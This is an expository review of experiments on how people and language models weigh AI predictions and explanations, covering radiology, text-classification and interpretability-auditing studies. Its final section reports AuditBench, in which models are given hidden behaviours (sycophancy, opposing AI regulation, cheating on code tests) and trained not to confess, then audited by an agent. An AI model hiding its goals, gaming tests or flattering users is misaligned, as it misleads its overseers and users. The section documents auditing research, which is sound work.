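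### What B believes about the highlights

B may also be reasoning correctly from a false belief. Her report of 35% follows from Bayes' rule if she thinks implausible highlights are only 1.26 times as common on wrong predictions as on correct ones. Both of her reports follow if she thinks such highlights appear on 58% of wrong predictions and 46% of correct ones.

The researcher can find out by asking her how many of 100 wrong predictions have implausible highlights, and how many of 100 correct ones. The ratio of her answers is the *perceived strength of the evidence*. Her overall weight of about one sixth is then the product of two fractions, the share of the evidence's true strength that she perceives and the share of that perceived strength that she applies:

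| B's answers (wrong, correct) | Perceived ratio | Share of true strength perceived | Share of perceived strength applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 4 | 100% | 16% |
| 60 and 30 | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 58 and 46 | 1.26 | 16% | 100% |

In the first row, B knows how informative the highlights are but needs someone to do the arithmetic for her. In the last row, she does the arithmetic correctly but needs better information about the highlights, or a reason to believe the information she has. These answers can mislead, as reported probabilities can, because she may work them out only when asked.

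People may also have reasons to discount evidence that the researcher takes at face value. In their experiment on survey estimates, Kim and colleagues modeled the survey as fully credible, so a participant who doubted the source would appear to underreact. To address perceived strength directly, one of their aids showed people how much information the survey contained compared with their own prior. This brought the average participant closer to Bayes' rule when the survey covered 158 people, but when it covered 5,208, the effect seemed to depend on how inclined people were to trust the source.

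### Radiologists and AI predictions

In the classifier study, the researcher knows the likelihood ratio because she set up the task, but nobody knows it for a radiologist who looks at an X-ray and then at an AI prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) still estimates the weights, using an experiment with 227 professional radiologists.

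The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford, with or without predictions from an AI system called CheXpert, and with or without the patient's clinical history. CheXpert gave a probability for each condition but no reasons, so the experiment tests how people use predictions, not explanations. For each condition, the radiologists set a slider to their estimate of the probability that it was present and said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. Some could win a $120 bonus under the binarized scoring rule. According to the instructions, giving their best estimate would maximise their expected payment, and they could follow a link to see the formula.

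Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once, but measuring revisions requires assessments of the same patient with and without the AI. To provide these, 33 radiologists assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier predictions. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five specialists at another hospital to estimate the probability of each condition, and counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on the two main conditions. When Agarwal and colleagues based the standard on the other participants' readings instead, the figure fell to 43%.

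Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%. The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues had to work out how far each prediction should have moved each radiologist. They treated the report she made without the AI as a record of what she had seen in the X-ray. They then trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from her unassisted reports on all conditions, the AI's predictions, and her identity. The AI's prediction should have shifted her log-odds by the log-odds of the statistical model's answer minus the log-odds of her unassisted report. This method works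 only if her reports capture everything that her reading and the AI's have in common. A radiologist may also read the same X-ray slightly differently the second time, so they used other radiologists' reports on the same patient to correct for this noise.

The subtraction matters because the AI's prediction and the radiologist's reading are based on the same image. Suppose a condition affects 15% of patients and the AI gives a probability of 30%. Taken alone, this is evidence for the condition. But if the AI usually gives 60% for X-rays that look as suspicious to the radiologist as this one, 30% is evidence against it. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of her own reading would move her probability in the wrong direction.

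The best-fitting version of the regression assumes that radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. It gives a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to the radiologist's own. Two versions that assume radiologists allow for overlap in the evidence fit much worse. The November 2025 version of the paper used a different statistical model to construct the benchmark and got almost the same weights, 0.26 and 0.87.

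The 0.26 compares radiologists' revisions with those of someone who counts the shared evidence twice. Moving less than that person is sensible, so the figure doesn't mean that radiologists moved a quarter as far as they should have. The AI's weight is 0.53 in the version that allows for overlap across all conditions. A radiologist who knew that the AI used the same image, and so discounted all its predictions by the same proportion, might produce much the same pattern as one who distrusted it.

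Underweighting can't by itself explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who gives her own reading full weight and the AI's evidence too little never does worse with the AI than without it. She moves towards the ideal probability but stops short, so whenever the AI changes her decision, it would have changed the ideal user's too. Ignoring the overlap can do harm, and the harm appeared where that explanation predicts it:

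| Revision if the AI's prediction were independent | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes, weighted by their frequency, almost cancel out, while the ideal user's error falls by 0.077. For comparison, the average error across the whole experiment was 0.22.

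Agarwal and colleagues measure these errors as the distance between the reported probability and 1 or 0, which isn't a proper scoring rule. If the true chance is 30%, an honest report has an expected error of 0.42, but a report of 0% has an expected error of only 0.30. An uncertain AI prediction that moved a radiologist from an overconfident 0% to an accurate 30% would therefore count as harm. But the estimated ideal user, measured in the same way, improves even when the AI is uncertain, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

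The weights also come from only the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI, and 33 of them were unpaid staff of one Vietnamese hospital group. Agarwal and colleagues didn't preregister this part of the analysis. As with user B, they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI works. In a survey at the end, only 16% of participants called the AI inaccurate, but we can't tell from that how much evidence they thought a prediction of 30% provided.

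Explanations may cause the same double counting, because they often point to something the user can already see. Suppose a participant in the classifier study sees the whole document, guesses from its layout that the model relied on the page header, and correctly puts the chance of error at 63%. The highlight then confirms her guess. If she treats it as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, she will estimate 87%.

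Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions. They also connect the low weight radiologists give the AI with *Not Learning from Others* (2022), in which John Conlon and colleagues had people guess the mix of coloured balls in an urn. Participants responded much less to balls a teammate had drawn than to balls they had drawn themselves, even when they watched the teammate draw. Distrust and confusion didn't account for the difference. The experiment didn't involve AI, but users may discount explanations for the same reason, since an explanation also contains evidence they didn't find themselves.

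### Estimates of cancer risk and decisions to recall

Radiologists can make the opposite mistake when they haven't read the mammogram themselves. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) describes an experiment on computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks mammograms as positive or negative for cancer. The researchers gave 28 radiologists the software's result, the shares of cancers and of healthy cases that it marks positive, and the share of patients who have cancer. The radiologists estimated the probability of cancer from this information, without seeing the mammogram.

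Participants' estimates were too high by an average of 30 percentage points. The share of patients with cancer was either 0.5% or 5%, and this difference had no detectable effect on their answers, though it should have had a large one. If the software catches 95% of cancers and wrongly marks 5% of healthy cases, a positive verdict means a 50% chance of cancer when 5% of patients have it, but only a 9% chance when 0.5% do. In Grether's terms, the weight on the prior was close to zero, though the researchers found that neglect of the prior didn't fully explain the errors.

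The size of the overestimate is less informative than it looks, because the correct answer was never much above 50%, and never above 5% after a negative verdict. Someone who set the slider at random would also have overestimated by a wide margin. But the radiologists weren't answering at random, since they gave higher probabilities after positive verdicts than after negative ones.

A second experiment tested whether decisions follow such estimates, using 25 lay participants instead of radiologists. They estimated the probability of cancer in some blocks of trials and decided whether to recall the patient for more tests in others. They overestimated the probability by 37 points on average and recalled 61% of patients. The estimates accounted for about half of the variation in recall decisions, even though people gave them in separate blocks. This suggests that much of the problem arose when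 people judged the probability of cancer, before they decided whether to recall the patient.

Participants could choose how much weight to give a missed cancer or a needless recall, so most recalls can't count as errors. A recall is clearly an error only when the software catches every cancer and its verdict is negative, because the probability of cancer is then zero and no weighting justifies a recall. Participants still recalled many of these patients.

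*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* suggests that the software could itself state the probability of cancer. *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* (Elsaesser, 2013), which was posted online long after it was written, describes a similar experiment from the 1980s, in which a program turned Bayesian calculations into sentences. For a chemical under review, the program would state how likely a positive test was for that class of chemical and say that the result made it "highly probable" that the chemical caused cancer.

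Elsaesser gave seven textbook probability problems to two groups of about 50 technical staff at a research company. One group's problems included the program's explanation. Most people who didn't see it neglected the prior, while the answers of those who did shifted noticeably towards the range that contained the Bayesian answer. This is an early comparison of explanations against a Bayesian benchmark. However, participants only had to choose one of five ranges, and some may have copied the answer, because explanations like the one above ended by stating it in words.

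### Reactions to uninformative details

A signal that is equally common whether the prediction is right or wrong has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Such a signal should add nothing, whatever weight someone gives to the evidence. When people react to it anyway, *b* can't describe their reaction.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to questions, with explanations of different lengths written by the model. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answers were right, even when they were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

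Irrelevant details can also make people less sure of what they already know. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) asked 379 people at an Italian university to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts or, in an abstract version, which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from. Participants were paid to report a probability after each of ten signals. They knew that 45% of signals would favour the true answer, 30% the wrong one and 25% neither. In one version of the theft story, the neutral signals were clues that mentioned neither suspect. In another, they were messages stating that there was no new information.

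The right response to a neutral signal is to repeat the previous probability. On average, people moved by 14 percentage points after an irrelevant clue, 10 after a neutral ball and 5 after a message that there was nothing new. Many went back to exactly 50%. When earlier signals favoured one suspect by a margin of one to four signals, people did so 15 to 28 percentage points more often after an irrelevant clue than after the no-information message. The gap between irrelevant clues and neutral balls was only 3 to 10 points, and those differences could be due to chance.

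People also answer 50% when they have no idea, so a reset to 50% might not mean that they had dropped their earlier belief. Albertazzi and colleagues therefore looked at what people reported after the next informative signal. If people had kept their earlier belief, they should have updated from it. Instead, their answers were on average about what they would have been if they had started again from 50%. Risk aversion could also push reports towards 50%, because the experiment paid the quadratic score in money, but that incentive was the same in every version.

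Participants could see the full history of signals in each round, so they hadn't forgotten the evidence. Someone who starts at 50% and sees three more signals for one suspect than for the other should be 77% sure, and a reset to 50% discards that evidence. In the classifier study, a participant who has correctly put the chance of error at 10% might go back to 50% after reading an irrelevant detail in an explanation. That is above the cut-off, so she would check the prediction and score 0.600 instead of an average of 0.903.

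In Grether's regression, a reset to 50% corresponds to a weight of zero on the prior. Albertazzi and colleagues sorted participants by the rule that best fitted their reports. One group updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires but reset after neutral signals. This group included 37% of the participants who saw irrelevant clues and 9% of those who saw no-information messages instead. A researcher who fitted one regression to everyone would find a moderately low weight on the prior, and could easily miss that some people kept nearly all of their prior while others repeatedly reset to 50%.

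## Two text-classification studies reanalysed

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and those who saw an AI's answer were more accurate when it came with randomly highlighted words. In the other, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative.

### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor, and online workers had written the other half as fakes for an earlier study. The AI was a linear classifier that gave each word a weight. It labelled 87% of the test reviews correctly.

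Each participant judged 20 test reviews after three practice reviews with the correct answers. They earned five cents per review plus two cents for each correct answer. Each condition had 80 participants, and these were some of the results:

| What participants saw beside the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
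| The label and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights but didn't show whether each word counted towards "genuine" or "fake". Other groups saw explanations without the label, and these helped only slightly. One participant noticed that the fake practice review was full of highlighted "my"s and "I"s, and used this as a rule. Lai and Tan suspected that without the practice reviews, the highlights might not have helped at all.

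They concluded that there was a trade-off between accuracy and human control, because people were most accurate when the AI influenced them most. They saw explanations as a way to reduce this trade-off, since the heatmap raised accuracy almost as much as the statement about the AI's performance did, without telling people outright to trust the AI.

### Book and beer reviews

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in Lai and Tan's experiment and others like it would have done better alone than with a person making the final decision. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

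About 100 participants in each condition judged whether 50 reviews were mostly positive or negative. One group read beer reviews and another read book reviews. The AI, a fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa, correctly classified 84% of the reviews in each set. Participants learned the correct answer after each review and earned five cents for every correct decision. They also received a bonus of 50 cents for exceeding 90% accuracy, or a dollar for exceeding 95%, so they couldn't earn a bonus by copying the AI.

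The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other groups saw these plus one of four explanations:

- highlights on the words that most supported the AI's answer
- highlights on the words that supported each of the two answers
- an adaptive version, which highlighted support for both answers only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%
- the adaptive version with phrases chosen by one of the researchers instead of the software.

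On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The beer reviews fit this conclusion, since highlights supporting the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews fit less well, since the same highlights raised accuracy by 5% on the AI's mistakes.

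Few people seem to have used the explanations to catch errors. When Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of participants' comments, 42% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

### What adding an explanation changed

Guo and colleagues report the behavioural value of each explanation as a change in the share of correct answers:

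| Reviews | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotel | Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Hotel | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book | Support for the AI's answer | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Book | Support for both answers | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Book | Adaptive | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Book | Adaptive, chosen by a researcher | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
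| Beer | Support for the AI's answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beer | Support for both answers | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| Beer | Adaptive | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beer | Adaptive, chosen by a researcher | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

These changes depend on the comparison group, which by Guo and colleagues' definition should see everything except the explanation. For the hotel reviews, this means people who saw the review and the AI's label. The original averages confirm that the table uses this group. The heatmap group scored 10.6 points more than the label-only group, and the group with similar reviews scored 7.8 points more, close to the 0.10 and 0.08 in the table. Compared with people who saw only the review, the gains would have been 21.4 and 18.6 points, but most of that would be due to the label.

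For the book and beer reviews, the comparison group also saw the AI's confidence, which makes it much harder for explanations to improve on that group's performance. In each set, the AI made 7 mistakes on the 25 reviews it was least confident about and only one on the other 25. Participants who saw the confidence figures therefore had a good warning of likely mistakes, while Lai and Tan's label-only group had none. Because the comparison groups had different information, the two sets of results don't show that explanations work better on hotel reviews than on beer reviews.

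### Why random highlights helped

The random heatmap shaded ten words chosen without regard to the classifier, yet it produced about two-thirds of the real heatmap's gain. The real heatmap's gain was larger by 0.03, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.06 if scores varied about equally in all the groups. So the content of the heatmap may have contributed to the gain, but most of the gain doesn't depend on it.

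In the classifier study, people who followed the placebo lost points, so comparing an explanation with the placebo made the explanation look better than it was. In the hotel study, the placebo raised scores, so the same comparison made the heatmap look worse than it was. The placebo probably helped because the hotel classifier was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that persuaded them to follow the classifier would raise their scores.

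Lai and Tan report that people followed the AI's label 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. They took this difference as evidence that people got something from the word weights beyond a placebo effect. The difference shows that people agreed with the AI more often, but not that they could better tell when the AI was right.

A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose someone follows a fraction *t* of the AI's labels, chosen without any idea of which are correct. Her accuracy is:

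0.87*t* + 0.13(1 − *t*)

The hypothetical participant would have to follow about 66% of the labels to score 61.9%, as the label-only group did. She would score 67.3% if she followed 73.4% of them and 71.2% if she followed 78.7%. Following the AI more often could therefore account for about 5 of the 7 percentage points gained with random highlights and 9 of the 10 gained with real ones.

The published averages also imply that people with the real heatmap followed about 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan found a significant difference with random highlights but not with the real heatmap, so there is little sign that the real heatmap helped people recognise the AI's mistakes.

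Another result from their experiment fits this account. They told some participants, falsely, that the AI was only 50% accurate, which would make its labels worthless. These people still followed it more, and scored higher, than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when they also told participants that the AI was correct "5 out of 10 times".

These results don't show that the label-only group behaved unreasonably. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was, and they had only three practice reviews to judge it by. Adding a single sentence about its accuracy raised scores by 12.7 points, slightly more than the heatmap did.

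### Whether the sentiment explanations had anything to add

Guo and colleagues explain the sentiment results by what people could already do. On both sets of reviews, most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's decisions already contained. The exception was highlighting support for the AI's answer on book reviews. They argue that doing this calculation before the study would have led researchers to predict that the explanations wouldn't work.

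The account is plausible, especially given how much people could already learn from the confidence figures. But it covers only the information that an explanation conveys by itself, which is the independent part of its human-complementary value. Highlights could also help people read the review more carefully, so an explanation with a value near zero might still help. The prediction was also made after the results were known, and the exception gained only 0.01, the same as the adaptive highlights on the same reviews.

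For the hotel reviews, the heatmap and the similar reviews each conveyed roughly 40% to 50% of the theoretic value on their own, and 26% to 39% of the human-complementary value. People with only the label had captured about 0.1, or a fifth of the theoretic value, so most of it was still available to gain.

From these rounded figures, the theoretic value is about 0.5. Half the reviews were fake, so guessing scores 0.5 and the ideal user would be almost perfect. That benchmark is surprisingly high, given that the classifier scored 87%. The text may contain much more information than the classifier used, or the clustering method may not have fully prevented overfitting, as it is meant to.

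Guo and colleagues also reconstructed the hotel explanations for these calculations, because Lai and Tan's data don't include the displays participants saw. They chose ten new random words for each random heatmap, so these heatmaps won't match the originals. In their main text, they say they used LIME for the real heatmaps, but in their appendix they describe picking the words with the largest classifier weights, as Lai and Tan did. None of this affects the changes in accuracy, which come from participants' recorded answers.

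### What yes-or-no answers can't show

Participants in both experiments chose between two answers and never reported a probability. We therefore cannot separate information they missed from information they misused, because the whole shortfall of anyone who beats the baseline counts as extraction loss. The classifier study has the same problem, since its participants chose only between accepting and checking.

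Suppose one person in the label-only group had no idea which labels to doubt, and another correctly suspected certain labels but didn't trust her own judgement enough to overrule them. If they gave the same answers, their data would be identical. So Guo and colleagues can estimate how much information people's answers lacked, but not how much of it people had noticed and failed to apply.

### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

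*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* divides the shortfall using only people's choices. It treats the decision-maker as choosing between the AI's answer and the one a person would give without help. Her *reliance level*, *γ*, is how often she picks the AI's answer when the two differ.

The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always using the AI's answer or always using the person's. The benchmark, R, is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who picks whichever answer is more likely to be right in each case. A third score, Rm, lies between the real decision-maker's own score and the benchmark. It is the best score attainable by someone who has to follow the AI exactly as often as she did:

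Rm(*γ*) = max E[*S*(*a*(*v*), *s*)], subject to Pr(*a* = AI's answer | the two answers differ) = *γ*

Here *a*(*v*) is the answer picked after seeing signal *v*, and the maximum is over all ways of picking. To find it, the researcher ranks the cases by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the person's. The constrained ideal user follows the AI from the top of the list until she has used up her quota. The shortfall then has two parts:

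Reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (Rm − behavioural score) / (R − baseline)

*Reliance loss* is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases.

The classifier study has no separate human answer, but checking can take its place, since the user either goes with the model or reads the document herself. The baseline is then 0.700 and the benchmark 0.788, as before. Users A, B and C from the earlier example accept everything, and user D notices only half of the implausible highlights. User E checks the right number of predictions but picks them at random:

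| User | Predictions accepted | Behavioural score | Best score at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% | 0.700 | 0.700 | 100% | 0 |
| D | 81% | 0.744 | 0.744 | 50% | 0 |
| E | 62% | 0.662 | 0.788 | 0 | 143% |

The ideal user also accepts 62%, so anyone who looked only at E's acceptance rate would think she relied on the model exactly as much as she should.

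### Results for the three experiments

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applies this division to a part of Bansal and colleagues' study that the 2026 reanalysis omits. Participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). People and the AI each got about two-thirds of them right. The explanations were short written arguments for one or two of the answers.

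In every group, people followed the AI more often than was ideal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected. But nearly all of their shortfall was discrimination loss, so persuading them to trust the AI less would have achieved little unless it also helped them see which answers to doubt. Explanations didn't significantly reduce discrimination loss or the loss from following the AI too often.

The size of the discrimination loss is less certain, because all participants answered the same 20 questions. An ideal decision-maker who learns from the experimental data can remember the correct answer to each question. The paper repeats the analysis with similar signals grouped together and reaches the same conclusions. But it checks for overfitting by splitting the data at random, which leaves the same questions in both halves. Part of the discrimination loss may therefore be due simply to the difficulty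 of LSAT questions.

For the hotel reviews, every group scored below the baseline of always following the AI, which would have been right 87% of the time. Even the ideal combination of human and AI answers was only slightly better. The paper concludes that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either alone.

The 2026 reanalysis finds a lot of room for improvement in the same experiment. This seems to contradict the 2024 result, but the two use different baselines. The 2026 baseline was guessing, which scores 50%, and the 2024 baseline was following the AI. There was plenty of room for explanations to improve people's answers, even though those answers had little to add to the AI's.

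The paper also finds that the heatmap and the statement of the AI's accuracy led to similar reliance losses, but discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. It suggests that the statement helped people tell which labels to follow. This is possible, but the statement was the same for every review, so it could help only in combination with something else, such as people's own confidence.

In the last experiment, from *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others made their own prediction first and then revised it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher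 discrimination loss.

The paper also finds that people scored higher when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no. Part of this difference comes from the quadratic rule, which the paper uses to score both kinds of answer. When the two outcomes are equally likely, someone with no information scores 0.75 by saying 50% but averages 0.5 by guessing yes or no.

### How the two divisions compare

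Reliance and discrimination losses are practical because researchers can compute them from yes-or-no answers, as long as they also know how people answer without help. In the hotel and LSAT experiments, nobody gave an answer before seeing the AI's, so the paper treats the human answer as a draw from the answers people give to the same question without help. This makes the reliance level harder to interpret. Unaided participants were barely better than chance on hotel reviews, so someone who ignored the AI would still have matched it about half the time and would appear to rely on it to that extent.

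The two divisions also measure different things. Users A, B and C all have a reliance loss of 100%, but A's reports contain no information, B's contain it at the wrong level, and C knows everything the ideal user knows. The reliance division can't distinguish them. It also doesn't show why E checks the wrong predictions. She might see no difference between the highlights, or she might report perfect probabilities and then ignore them. Extraction and use losses would show which, but only if she reported probabilities.

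The reliance division shows directly whether a person follows the AI too often, which extraction and use losses don't. This can matter to someone deciding whether to issue a general warning about the AI or to change what people see in each case.

However, a reliance loss doesn't mean that a general warning to check more often would work. User D has no discrimination loss, but she doesn't know which other predictions to check, because she has mistaken half of the implausible highlights for plausible ones. If she checked another 19 at random from those she now accepts, she would check as many as the ideal user, but her score would fall from 0.744 to 0.710. The paper acknowledges that in practice, steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

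Researchers can compute both divisions if they collect people's unaided answers, the probabilities they give and their final decisions. The re-arrest experiment comes closest to collecting all three, because its participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer for every defendant.

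## Testing tools for inspecting language models

The third example that Guo and colleagues analyse also relies on yes-or-no answers, but a language model gave them instead of people. It examined another model's internal features and judged whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. Two larger projects from 2026 also tested such tools on AI agents and investigated why the tools helped them so little.

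### Sparse autoencoders and planted traits

Each layer of a language model turns every word of a text into a long list of numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret because most of them help represent many different things. To get around this, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds each list from a few features drawn from a large set. The texts on which a feature is active often have something obvious in common. For example, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows a feature from a news article classifier that is active on words about sports statistics.

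Researchers usually have a language model read some texts that activate a feature and write a short label for the feature. The label is a guess, so information can get lost before the label reaches any user. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in their design, goals and experimental settings make it hard to conclude how well sparse autoencoders work.

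One way to test a tool for inspecting language models is an auditing task. Researchers train a model to have a hidden trait, and an investigator who doesn't know the trait uses the tool to try to find it. The trait is the state the investigator has to infer, and the researchers know it because they planted it. With an ordinary model, nobody could be sure of the right answer.

### The toxic-training audit

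Guo and colleagues trained two language models on a public collection of online comments, one on the toxic comments and the other on the rest. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the comment. The user saw the comment, the continuation and the labels of up to five features, and had to say whether the model trained on toxic comments had written the continuation. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0, so guessing would average about 0.5.

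| Features shown | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

(The 0.07 is probably a misprint, since every other interval extends 0.01 on either side.)

An ideal user's score rises with the number of features up to three, then levels off. Three features supply about 96% of the theoretic value, the most an ideal user could gain from everything on the screen. Guo and colleagues conclude that the users extracted too little of the available information, and suggest remedies such as training.

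The user in every case was the language model Qwen3-14B. As with the hotel reviews, we can't tell from its yes-or-no answers whether it missed the information or misused it. It may have gotten little information from the features, in which case training it on what they mean might help. Or it may have estimated the chance of toxic training well but flagged a model only when that chance was very high. Its prompt would then need to say that wrongly flagging a model is no worse than failing to flag one that had toxic training.

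One inconclusive clue is that the gain doubled between three and five features, although the last two added almost no information. Qwen3-14B apparently did better when given much the same information again in different words. Perhaps it had interpreted some of the first three labels wrongly, or perhaps it had interpreted them correctly but needed more evidence to answer "Yes".

Hullman proposes asking users of this audit for the probability that the model was trained on toxic data, and scoring those probabilities with a proper scoring rule. Researchers could then calculate extraction loss and use loss separately, and see whether one or two features had shifted the probabilities without changing any yes-or-no answers. They may not need to ask for the probabilities, because a language model computes one for every possible next word, so they could record how likely "Yes" was compared with "No"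 in each case. That number may be badly calibrated, but the calibrated score corrects for this.

A more basic problem is that the published prompts don't explain that half the continuations come from the toxic-trained model, how the answers will be scored, or how the features relate to the training data. They ask whether the model "is toxic/harmful", and mention exposure to toxic content during training only as something to consider. If the toxic-trained model continues a polite comment politely, "No" is a reasonable answer but counts as an error. By the standard Hullman and colleagues apply to human experiments, the shortfall isn't good evidence that the user made mistakes.

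Only the prompt with features also begins by giving Qwen3-14B the role of a security analyst. This probably made little difference, since the prompt with a single feature had the same introduction and produced no gain. It can't explain the rise from one feature to five, because those prompts share a template.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of tools on 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

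The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
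|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Batch text completion | Has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Batch user sampling | Has the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Batch prefilling | Supplies the first words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | Describes 50 conversations run by an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

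In the batch versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the first three tools gave success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chatting.

Five tools read or altered the models' internal activity. On models with the milder training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the behaviour had been planted through documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% when it had been planted through conversations. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered average success by almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model, with some exceptions. For example, on one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with them and in 1 of 16 without.

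An earlier summary by Sheshadri and colleagues gives slightly different figures, such as about 37% for the agent with no extra tool. They later found an error in some models' training data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments.

### Why good evidence didn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether the outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes, which roughly match the steps between seeing an explanation and acting on it.

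In two-thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never tried it. On the behaviours that the batch version reliably uncovered in document-trained models, the agent with the ordinary version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. But underuse can't explain all of the difference between about 35% and 58%. The helper model also wrote more varied prompts, which gave an agent with the batch version more information as well as less work.

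Even when the agent read a tool's output, it could give too much weight to misleading parts of it. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself, which agents without them hardly ever raised. With the summaries, agents found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. An agent that follows a false lead also misses the evidence it would otherwise have collected. This can't happen in the classifier study, where each participant sees the same highlights whatever she does.

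In other runs the agent, like Bilal, had a good clue but didn't work out what it implied. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues illustrate this failure with cases but don't estimate how often it happened.

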